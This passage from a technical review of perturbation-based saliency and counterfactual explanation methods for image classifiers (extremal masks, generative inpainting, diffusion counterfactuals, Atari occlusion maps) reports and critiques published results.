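In their experiments, $f_0$ is the score of the intact picture. They call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation.

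To enforce the target area, they sort the mask values and compare them with a list of zeros followed by ones, with as many ones as there are pixels to keep. For a mask of four pixels with half the area kept, the list is 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the sorted values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the squared differences add up to 0.34. A very large weight on this sum keeps the area almost exactly at its target and pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

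In a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent of the pixels gave a higher score than the whole picture, which suggests that some of the removed pixels had lowered the score. Fong and colleagues also found that larger masks always gave higher scores, up to the area $a^*$, for 98.45 per cent of the ImageNet validation pictures. On the PASCAL pointing game with VGG16, the new masks scored 88.0 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for RISE in the same software.

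In theory, no smooth mask smaller than an extremal mask reaches the same score. But gradient descent can miss better masks, and Fong and colleagues searched only six mask areas between 5 and 80 per cent of the picture. Failing to find a smaller mask is therefore evidence that none exists, but it doesn't prove it.

### Predicting the mask in one pass

Searching for a mask anew in every picture is too slow for video. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network that receives a picture and a class and outputs a mask directly. They train it to minimise

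$$-\log p_{\text{in}} + \lambda_1\, p_{\text{out}}^{\,\gamma} + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_3\, \bar{m}.$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the class probability when only the selected region remains, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the class probability when that region is removed. The first two terms favour a high $p_{\text{in}}$ and a low $p_{\text{out}}$, so the objective combines preservation with deletion. The other two terms are total variation, which favours smooth masks, and the average mask value $\bar{m}$, which favours small ones. The constants $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$, $\lambda_3$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms.

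Dabkowski and Gal trained the network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures. At first it always selected the dominant object, regardless of the requested class. They corrected this by requesting a false class 30 per cent of the time and penalising any mask the network produced for it. The finished network processes more than 100 pictures per second. For GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around its masks missed the object in 36.9 per cent of cases, compared with the 43.1 per cent that Fong and Vedaldi reported for individually optimised masks. A fixed box in the centre of every picture missed the object in 46.3 per cent of cases.

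Better boxes don't necessarily mean better explanations. The mask network has learned from many pictures what objects look like, so a clean outline may reflect that training rather than what the classifier uses. Part of the mask network also came from a classifier already trained on ImageNet. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the mask network might be biased. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, with a randomly initialised mask network and again obtained clear masks. This shows that the method doesn't need a pretrained network, but the second network could still introduce a bias learned during training.

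### Lost evidence or a strange picture

All these methods treat a fall in the class score as a loss of evidence. The score can also fall because the altered picture is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bird photograph that VGG19 labelled "ptarmigan" with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with values drawn from a normal distribution lowered the probability to 0.19, while doing the same to a patch of background lowered it to 0.16. Judged by the fall in score alone, the background patch would count as more important than the part of the bird.

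Agarwal and Nguyen report a more extreme case in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. A grey square over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there. They also used LIME to make 100,000 partly grey copies of 200 photographs. A classifier gave about a fifth of the copies one of three labels, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), because it was responding to the pattern of grey pieces.

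Each common replacement has its own problems. A constant colour can add evidence for another class. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a green patch suggests grass and so raises the probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. Like LIME's average colours, a constant colour can also hide the importance of regions that already have that colour. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) raises this problem in a study of flood detection from radar images.

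Blurring can leave too much evidence for the correct class in a picture. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire pictures as strongly as Fong and Vedaldi had, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32. For such pictures, no blur mask can bring the score close to zero.

In another test, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled each hole in four ways. One used an inpainter, a network that fills a hole with content that fits its surroundings. They measured how often Inception-v3, another classifier, still predicted the right species.

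| Content of the hole | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes the evidence more effectively than blur or grey. But noise gave the lowest accuracy, and it also produces very unnatural pictures. We can't tell from accuracy alone how much of each drop comes from the missing bird and how much from the strange filling.

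In training, Dabkowski and Gal replaced the removed pixels with a blurred version of the picture half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that their masking network couldn't adapt to a single replacement. This improved the masks, but the altered pictures were still unnatural. Retraining the classifier on pictures with holes would address this, but the explanation would then apply to a different classifier.

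Researchers are still looking for a good simple replacement for removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares at least eleven, including shuffled pixels and pictures with scrambled frequencies, because the choice also affects the metrics used to rank explanation methods. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons in which zero, which usually means black, gave unreliable results. According to one of those comparisons, the choice has to depend on the task and field of application.

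### Averaging over plausible fillings

The averaging that Covert and colleagues recommend asks what the classifier would answer if it knew everything except the content of the hole. Let $x_r$ be the pixels in region $r$ and $x_{\setminus r}$ all the others. The average is

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\, p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, \tilde{x}_r) \,\big].$$

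A generative model draws several fillings $\tilde{x}_r$ that fit the visible pixels, and the classifier's scores for the completed pictures are averaged. Suppose a hole covers a dog's head and the model draws ten fillings. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the six that contain a dog's head and 0.1 for the four that contain a bush, so the average is 0.58. If the intact picture scored 0.92, removing the head lowers the score by 0.34.

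Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combine this idea with a learned mask. Their method, FIDO (Fill-In the DropOut region), learns for each pixel a probability $\theta_u$ of keeping it. At every step it draws several masks $z$ of zeros and ones from these probabilities, fills the holes and scores the results. With 1 for a kept pixel, the preservation version minimises

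$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{Bern}(\theta)}\big[ -s_c(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \big], \qquad s_c = \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c},$$

where $\phi(x,z)$ is the filled picture. The probabilities $\theta$ form the saliency map, which takes about a minute to compute on one graphics processor. Chang and colleagues chose preservation because deletion produced more artefacts. They suspect that deletion is too easy, since the classifier has 999 other classes and a change that raises any of them will lower the score.

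They compared six fillings on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet as the classifier. One measure was Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric. To compute it, one draws the smallest box around the important pixels, crops the original picture to that box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. If the box covers a fraction $a$ of the picture and the classifier gives the class probability $p$, the metric is $\log\max(a, 0.05) - \log p$. A small crop that the classifier still recognises gives a low value. The other measure was how often the box missed the object.

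| Filling | Saliency metric (lower is better) | Object missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training pictures | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colour | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Generative adversarial network | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The last two rows show neural networks that fill in missing parts of pictures, and the generative adversarial network (GAN) was the stronger of the two. Its maps were more compact and had fewer stray spots outside the object. They scored best on the saliency metric but worst at locating objects. Chang and colleagues argue that a map shouldn't have to match a box drawn by a person, because the classifier may need only a few pixels, and some of those may lie outside the object. In a picture of a tench (a fish), for example, FIDO highlighted the net around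 it.

This improvement required more than the generator. When Chang and colleagues added the same GAN to Fong and Vedaldi's search, they had to convert the search's graded mask to zeros and ones. The saliency metric then ranged from 0.535 to 1.426, depending on the threshold. On the same 1,000 pictures, FIDO scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with the GAN.

Chang and colleagues also ranked the pixels by importance and counted how many they had to replace to lower the class score. FIDO with the GAN needed the fewest, but they used the same GAN to replace the pixels in the test, which may have favoured that combination. They point out that FIDO with the other two context-based fillings also did better than FIDO with blur or random colours.

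### Information-gain maps

The GAN in FIDO gives a single filling for each hole, so it doesn't average over alternatives. Yi and colleagues trained a network that gives probabilities for the pixel values of an 8-by-8 patch from the surrounding 24-by-24 region. They draw eight fillings for each patch, average the classifier's outputs to estimate $p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$, and compute

$$\mathrm{PMI}_i(c) = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}.$$

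This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is the number of bits of support that patch $i$ gives to class $c$. In the example of the dog's head, it is $\log_2(0.92/0.58)$, or about 0.67 bits. A negative value means that the patch counts against the class. The information gain is the average over all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, \mathrm{PMI}_i(c).$$

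Information gain measures how much the patch matters to the whole prediction, which is useful when no class dominates. For one photograph, VGG19's three highest probabilities were 0.20 for "zucchini", 0.18 for "slug" and 0.14 for "acorn". The information-gain map showed that the classifier was responding to a herb at the bottom of the picture.

With the new fillings, replacing background patches no longer changed the output much, and the map of the ptarmigan concentrated on the bird. Yi and colleagues compared their support maps with maps from related perturbation and mask methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. When they removed pixels in order of importance, the class probability fell fastest with the support maps, whether they filled the holes with grey or with a GAN.

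The negative values can help explain mistakes. VGG19 labelled a picture of an ox as a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. The face supported "ox", but the horns counted against it and supported "hartebeest". Yi and colleagues attribute this to the training pictures, in which every hartebeest has horns but some oxen don't.

The maps take just under half an hour per picture to compute on one graphics processor. Yi and colleagues report that using two fillings per patch instead of eight gives almost the same maps in a quarter of the time.

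### When the generator puts the evidence back

A good generator can put back the feature that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their eyes, and the hole covers the only visible eye in a photo of a dog. The generator uses the rest of the face to fill the hole, so it draws an eye every time. The class score stays the same and the eye appears unimportant, although the classifier depends on it completely and a grey square in its place would have lowered the score.

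Yi and colleagues accept part of this consequence. In their method, a patch scores highly only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. They use patches because a single pixel is almost perfectly predictable from its neighbours. The average measures what a region adds to the information in the rest of the picture, which is worth measuring but doesn't show which pixels the classifier's calculation uses. Larger holes reduce the conflict, since a generator is less likely to fill in a dog when no part of the dog remains visible.

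The preservation game makes the problem worse because it keeps the object and has the generator fill in the background. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 bird photographs with the type of GAN that FIDO uses, the GAN added feathers and beaks to the background. A small mask could then preserve the class score partly because the generator had added bird parts. This can't fully explain FIDO's good score on the saliency metric, which uses crops of the original picture, but it casts doubt on the claim that the small regions were sufficient by themselves.

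Agarwal and Nguyen therefore used deletion, where the generator has to continue the background over the object, which is closer to what it was trained to do. They added an inpainter to a sliding square, to LIME and to a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's search. The table compares the results on 2,000 ImageNet pictures by the deletion score that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE (lower is better).

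| Method | Object missed, original | With inpainter | Deletion score, original | With inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Simplified mask search | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The inpainter improved every method on both measures, but it contributed little to the simplified search's success at finding objects. Fong and Vedaldi's original search missed the object in 29.35 per cent of cases. Simplifying the search lowered this to 24.4 per cent, and adding the inpainter lowered it by another 0.37 points. Even without the inpainter, the simplified search did better than FIDO, which missed the object in 27.9 per cent of cases and had a deletion score of 0.164. The deletion score has a weakness here, because computing it involves replacing pixels with a constant value, which creates the unnatural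 pictures that the inpainter is meant to avoid.

Another worry is that explaining one black box now depends on a second, the generator. Yi and colleagues reply that anyone can inspect the generated patches and see how they affect the result. Someone inspecting the patches will notice a beak in the sky, but is much less likely to notice that the generator produces some plausible contents too often and others too rarely, which would also distort the average. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only be as good as the generator, and expect it to improve as generators do.

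### Diffusion models

Recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *IBO* (2024) applies one to microscope images of tissue. It trains the model only on tissue without cancer, so the model fills a cancerous region with healthy-looking tissue instead of restoring the evidence of cancer. This works because the researchers already know which evidence they want to remove. If a classifier relied on something unexpected, such as a hospital's label on the image, they would not know to exclude it from the generator's training data.

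*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, to replace the regions that an explanation ranks highest with content for the classifier's second most likely class. It then measures how far the prediction moves towards that class. The method replaces at most half the picture, because Stable Diffusion often just adds another object when the hole is larger. It also leaves out classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw reliably, so it can't test explanations that involve them.

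*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes generated fillings as staying within the distribution of natural pictures. The feathers and beaks in Agarwal and Nguyen's backgrounds show that this depends on the generator and the hole. Even a good filling can leave a visible outline of the removed object, so *Inpainting Insights* (2026) enlarges the holes before filling them. It adds generated fillings to LIME and compares them with eight simpler replacements. The generated pictures looked more realistic and produced more consistent activity deep inside the classifier. This is good evidence that they are less unusual inputs for the classifier, but a realistic filling can still contain the information the researcher meant to remove.

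## Editing an image until the classifier changes its answer

Unlike a mask, a counterfactual image shows what would have to replace the evidence to change the label, such as a black beak in place of an orange one. However, searching for the smallest change that alters the label usually produces one that people can't see. Researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting changes inside the network, by copying regions from real pictures, and by searching only among pictures that a generative model can produce.

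### The nearest input with a different output

To compute the nearest input with a chosen output $y'$, Wachter and colleagues turn the condition $f(x') = y'$ into a penalty and solve

$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The first term is the penalty, and $d$ is again the distance between the inputs. They solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and repeat until the output is close enough to $y'$. They start the search from several random points in case it gets stuck, and the different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

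Take a classifier with two features that answers "yes" when $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 30$ is at least zero. The input $(2, 1)$ scores −20, so the answer is "no", and the target is the boundary, $y' = 0$. If $d$ is the squared distance, the solution for a given $\lambda$ has the score $-20/(1+25\lambda)$, which is −0.77 for $\lambda = 1$ and −0.008 for $\lambda = 100$. As $\lambda$ grows, the input approaches

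$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w = (2,1) + \tfrac{20}{25}\,(3,4) = (4.4,\ 4.2),$$

where $w = (3, 4)$ holds the two weights.

If $d$ is the sum of the absolute changes, changing only the second feature, which has the larger weight, gives the smallest distance, and the answer is $(2, 6)$. The distance that worked better on the law school data divides each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation. If this is 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second, raising the first feature by 6.67 gives a distance of 3.33 and raising the second by 5 gives a distance of 5, so the answer is $(8.67, 1)$. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but the explanation involves both features, only the second, or only the first, depending on the distance used.

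The nearest input may also be impossible. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.9 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the solution closer to the original input. No such simple rule determines which combinations of pixels form a possible photograph.

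### Why the nearest image looks the same

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Changing one number from 0 to 255 moves the score by only 0.255. Changing every number by 1 would be invisible to a person, but it would raise the score by about 150 if each change were in the direction that increases it.

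*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) adds a second reason that applies to deep networks. Each layer can amplify a change in its input, so a carefully chosen change can grow exponentially with depth. If each of 16 layers made the change 1.5 times larger, it would be about 657 times larger at the end.

The nearest counterfactual image is usually an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues point out that the two are defined in essentially the same way, since DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, also looks for the smallest change that alters the label. They conclude that a counterfactual has to be a possible input as well as a close one. In their view, counterfactuals won't reliably explain image classifiers until researchers can better describe what natural images have in common.

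### Limiting changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues penalise changes in the network's intermediate layers. Let $M(x')$ be the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so that $M$ is negative once the label has changed. Let $C^{(l)}(x)$ be the output of layer $l$. They minimise

$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2 + \lambda'\sum_{l}\big\lVert C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2,$$

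with $T = -2$, $\lambda' = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$ for most tests. The middle term, called a perceptual loss, makes it costly to use a tiny pixel change that grows from layer to layer. Minimising it keeps $x'$ within a certain distance of $x$ as measured in those layers, which is the "perceptual ball" of the title. Elliott and colleagues then compute the size of the change at each pixel and use the result as a saliency map.

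With the penalty, the changes concentrate on the object, as on the butterfly in a photograph of a butterfly among flowers. The table compares the maps made with the penalty, without it, and by the best of the other methods tested.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object missed (lower is better) | 46% | 43% | 44% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
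| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

The penalty helps on every measure. The small lead over other methods in locating objects is less certain, because Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise by testing on 1,000 images that apparently made up half of the test set.

The altered pictures still look identical to the originals. Elliott and colleagues think that the penalty stops the amplification between layers, but that small changes to many pixels can still change the label. The method therefore produces a good saliency map, but people can't see from the altered picture what would have to be different for the label to change.

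### Swapping regions with a real picture

One way to make the change visible is to take the new content from a real photograph. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with a photograph that the classifier labels $c$ and a second photograph that it labels $c'$, and look for the fewest regions to copy from the second into the first to change its label to $c'$. They copy regions inside the network:

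1. Split the network after its last convolutional layer. The first part turns a photograph into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers, and the second part turns the grid into class probabilities. For their bird classifier, the grid has 7 by 7 cells.
2. Replace one cell of the first photograph's grid with one cell of the second's and run the second part of the network. Do this for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs.
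3. Keep the replacement that gives $c'$ the highest probability.
4. Repeat with further cells until $c'$ is the top label.

If $F(I)$ is the grid of the first photograph and $F(I')$ that of the second, the mixed grid is

$$F(I^*) = (1-a)\circ F(I) + a\circ P\,F(I').$$

The vector $a$ is 1 for each replaced cell and 0 for the rest, and the matrix $P$ determines where each cell of the second photograph goes. The search is greedy, so it may miss a smaller set of cells that changes the classifier's answer only when they are replaced together.

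Since the search continues until the label changes, the useful measure is the number of replacements. Handwritten digits needed an average of 2.67 out of 16 cells. Birds needed an average of 7.4 out of 49 when Goyal and colleagues chose the second species at random, and 5.3 when they chose a similar species. The chosen cells lay on the bird 97 per cent of the time. The most important cell in the first photograph stayed the same in 78 per cent of cases when the second photograph was replaced with another of the same species, but in 42 per cent when the new photograph showed a different species, so the explanation depends on the second species.

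The replaced region and its replacement showed the same body part only 20 per cent of the time. In one example, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Goyal and colleagues illustrate their results with composite pictures, in which a patch of one bird covers part of the other. The network classified the mixed grid, not these composites, and there may be no photograph that produces that grid.

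A study with 26 graduate students in machine learning tested whether the explanations help people. The students learned to distinguish pairs of bird species. When they made a mistake in training, one group saw the decisive regions of the two birds, another saw a saliency map from Grad-CAM, and a third was only told that the answer was wrong. In the test that followed, the first group scored 78.8 per cent, the second 74.3 and the third 71.1. The first group's lead over the Grad-CAM group was significant only at the 51 per cent confidence level, and its lead over the group with no explanation only at 87 per cent, so the study doesn't establish that the explanations help more than either alternative.

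Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, changed the search to favour swaps between matching parts, such as a beak for a beak. They used a second network, trained without class labels, to measure how well two cells match. They also let the search choose from several photographs of the other species, and saved time by testing only the 10 per cent of cell pairs that matched best. The table shows the results for the same type of bird classifier.

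| Search | Same body part | Replacements | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Goyal and colleagues | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Favouring matching parts | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| Several source photographs | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| Both, testing only the best matches | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations remain faithful because the second network only guides the choice of cells, while the original classifier still determines the label. This is true of each swap, but favouring matching parts alone raised the number of replacements from 5.5 to 6.8. The increase suggests that many of the swaps with the strongest effect on the classifier replaced one body part with a different one. If a classifier does respond to legs where a head should be, an explanation that favours matching parts hides that behaviour.

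In their own teaching experiment, with 25 paid participants and 155 pairs of species, people who saw the new explanations scored 80.5 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for the older method. On pictures chosen because the new method matched parts much better, the scores were 82.1 and 64.3 per cent. Everyone in this experiment saw explanations, so it doesn't show how much explanations add to the photographs. Both experiments measured how well people learned to recognise birds, not how well they could predict the classifier's answers.

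### Searching among generated pictures

A generative model can change features that no second photograph supplies in the right position. It turns a list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into a picture $G(z)$. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\min_{z'}\;\; \lambda\,\ell\big(f(G(z')),\,c'\big) + d\big(x,\,G(z')\big),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives the label $c'$. If the generator only produces natural pictures, most adversarial patterns are out of reach. The previous section's generators filled holes in a picture, whereas here the generator can redraw all of it.

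Early methods used GANs. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes PIECE as modifying the features of the latent code that matter most to the classification. StylEx searches StyleGAN's latent code for the visual attributes behind a classifier's decisions. In 2022, Vandenhende and colleagues still considered realistic counterfactuals difficult to generate, and thought this limited many such methods to small problems. Researchers have since largely moved to diffusion models.

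Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, found that staying among natural pictures isn't enough, because a classifier can also respond erratically to small changes within that range. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), works as follows:

1. Train a copy $\hat f$ of the classifier $f$ whose output changes more smoothly, so that the search follows broad trends in the output rather than small irregularities.
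2. Add noise $\varepsilon$ to the current picture $z$, which starts as the original, and let the diffusion model remove it in a series of denoising steps $d$. Then change the picture in the direction that lowers the copy's score for the original class: $z \leftarrow z - \gamma\,\nabla(\hat f\circ d\circ\cdots\circ d)(z+\varepsilon)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
3. Restore the original pixels in some regions to keep the change small, and block changes that an earlier counterfactual for the same picture already used.
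4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the original classifier's score falls below a threshold.
5. Start again to find a different counterfactual. At the end, group similar edits from the whole collection and rank them.

Calculating the gradient through the denoising steps suppresses the parts of it that lead away from natural pictures.

Bender and colleagues tested SCE on classifiers with known flaws. For one of them, they added a mark like a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it coincided with smiling, and trained a classifier to detect smiles. They compared SCE with three earlier diffusion methods on these measures:

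- **Labels changed:** the share of pictures for which the method changed the classifier's label.
- **Confirmed:** the share of those edits that also changed the label given by a second copy of the classifier, trained from a different random start. An adversarial pattern that depends on the exact weights should fail this test.
- **Sparsity:** one minus the ratio of the average change to the largest change across a set of attributes. It is 100 per cent if only one attribute changes.
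- **Errors removed:** the relative fall in the classifier's errors after retraining with the help of the edits. A simulated user who knows the right answer judges each edit, and the test pictures have no link between tag and smile.

| Method | Labels changed | Confirmed | Sparsity | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 29.3% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
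| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 72.5% | 69.6% |

DiME changed most of the labels, but the second copy of the classifier confirmed its edits for only about 11 per cent of the pictures. A high share of changed labels is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are good. The confirmation test may favour SCE, which searches with one trained copy of the classifier and is then tested on another. The fall in errors is better evidence because Bender and colleagues measured it on separate pictures.

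SCE did less well on microscope images of tissue, where all the malignant training samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. It changed 53 per cent of the labels and removed 22 per cent of the errors, compared with 16.3 per cent for the next best method.

Bender and colleagues also tested SCE with parts removed one at a time, using artificial pictures of a square on a plain background. Removing the diffusion model reduced the share of confirmed edits from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent. Without the smooth copy, the method changed only 2 per cent of the labels.

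None of these measures assesses realism. Bender and colleagues argue that showing what the classifier relies on matters more than image quality. They also used a simulated user instead of people in the repair experiment, because people may favour explanations that match their expectations. This leaves open whether a person who doesn't already know the flaw would recognise it in the edits.

### What the generator adds

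These edits look natural because the generator has learned which features usually occur together. Suppose a classifier of blond hair uses only hair colour, and most bearded faces in the generator's training images have dark hair. To produce a face that isn't blond, the generator may darken the hair and also add a beard. Someone comparing the two faces could easily conclude that the classifier also relies on beards.

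Bender and colleagues report that, for a classifier of blond hair, SCE produced some edits that changed the hair colour and others that changed how male or female the face looked. They conclude that the classifier uses gender as a shortcut. This is plausible, since blond hair and gender are correlated in the training photographs, but a generator trained on similar photographs can learn the same correlation. If the hair colour changes slightly along with the face, the edit alone doesn't show which change altered the label.

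The generator may also be unable to produce some features. If none of its training images had a copyright tag, for example, it can't add one, so the search must change the label another way or fail.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) shows that a convincing edit proves little about a classifier. It uses StyleGAN2 to turn medical images of healthy people into images of patients, and the reverse, without any classifier. The method compares two collections of images, separates what they share from what is specific to each, and swaps only the specific part. He and Gori present it as an advantage that their edits don't inherit a classifier's biases. But this is a disadvantage for someone who wants to find those biases, because the edits would look the same whatever the classifier relied on.

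*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem: it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about images, or a by-product of the search. *Looking in the mirror* also reports that efforts to make counterfactuals plausible often make them less faithful to the model.

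Better generators don't necessarily solve this. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains classifiers of time series rather than images, warns that a more powerful generator can raise the measured faithfulness of explanations while making that measure less meaningful. The generator's uncertainty estimates were wrong on the data where its explanations scored best. *GRAIL* therefore tests the generator directly by checking how often real values fall within its predicted ranges.

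*CLEAR* (2026) carries a related risk. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that gives an explicit direction for each step from noise to picture. When the classifier's gradient conflicts with the generator's direction at a step, *CLEAR* adjusts the classifier's influence. This should produce more natural pictures, but if the classifier relies on something unusual, the conflict may be evidence of that, which the adjustment could hide.

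### Separate edits and repairs

In the beard example, darkening only the hair and then adding only the beard would settle the question. If the first edit changes the label and the second does not change the score, the beard came from the generator. This test requires a way to change one feature at a time.

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, let the generator change only a region chosen in advance. If that region is the hair, only a change to the hair can have changed the label. But the user must already suspect which region matters, and the method can't separate features that overlap, such as the hair's colour and texture.

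Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, separate features inside a foundation model, a large network whose internal description of a picture other classifiers can reuse. They express this description $z$ as a combination of directions $v_k$ with coefficients $c_k$, where each direction should ideally stand for one visual feature. To edit a picture, they change one coefficient to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real pictures,

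$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k,$$

and a diffusion model draws the result. When they rank directions by their effect on a classifier, they run the actual classifier on the new picture. They count a success only if the label changes and the foundation model's description of the new picture confirms that coefficient $k$ moved as intended.

Because this needs no gradients, it is up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier methods. But its edits are less useful for repairs, at least on the artificial pictures of squares, where repairs based on them removed 77.0 per cent of the errors, compared with 90.6 per cent for SCE.

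Bender and colleagues tested a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. Edits along a direction labelled "tracks" changed the classifier's answer in 40 confirmed cases. The pairs of pictures showed that this label was misleading, because the direction represented a central view along a receding track rather than rails in general. One round of retraining against this shortcut raised accuracy, averaged over groups with and without the feature, from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent.

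The confirmation shows that the intended feature changed, but not that everything else stayed the same, so another change in the picture could have caused the new label. Bender and colleagues call scores such as the share of confirmed edits "necessary but not sufficient", since a meaningless change that works on several models can also score well. They give most weight to whether the edits help repair the classifier, as measured on real, unedited pictures.

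## Blurring the screen of an Atari agent

Occlusion sensitivity can be applied to a game-playing agent almost unchanged, using a game frame instead of a photograph. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) moved a small blur over the screens of agents trained on six games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console whose games are a standard test for reinforcement learning. They made maps for whole stretches of play and watched them as videos to find out what strategies the agents had learned. Earlier work on such agents had mostly used gradient maps, which Greydanus and colleagues found hard to interpret.

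### The blur and the two scores

Each agent uses an actor-critic network that receives one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels at each step. Convolutional layers process the frame and pass the result to an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose internal state carries information from one frame to the next. A final layer computes the critic's value estimate $V$ and one logit for each action.

Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$ and $A(I_t)$ a copy of it blurred with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. To perturb the frame around the pixel $(i,j)$, one mixes the two:

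$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M_{ij}) + A(I_t)\odot M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij}(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-i)^2+(v-j)^2}{2\cdot 25}\right).$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 at its centre, 0.61 at a distance of five pixels and 0.14 at ten, so the blur fades out without a visible edge. Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as making the agent less certain about where things are, but for very small objects it is closer to deletion. If a white ball one pixel wide lies on a black background, a blur centred on it leaves that pixel with about 2 per cent of its brightness. Blurring a region of uniform colour doesn't change it, so empty space far from any object scores zero, even if the agent relies on its being empty.

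Two scores measure the effect on the actor and on the critic:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\rVert^2, \qquad S_V(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\big(V(I_{1:t})-V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2.$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only frame $t$ blurred. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. Squaring removes the sign, so neither map shows whether a region raised or lowered the output.

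They centred the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 positions per frame instead of 6,400. This loses little, because almost every pixel lies within two pixels of a centre in each direction, where the mask is still at least 0.85. Each run of the network gives both scores, but mapping 2,000 frames still takes about 514,000 runs.

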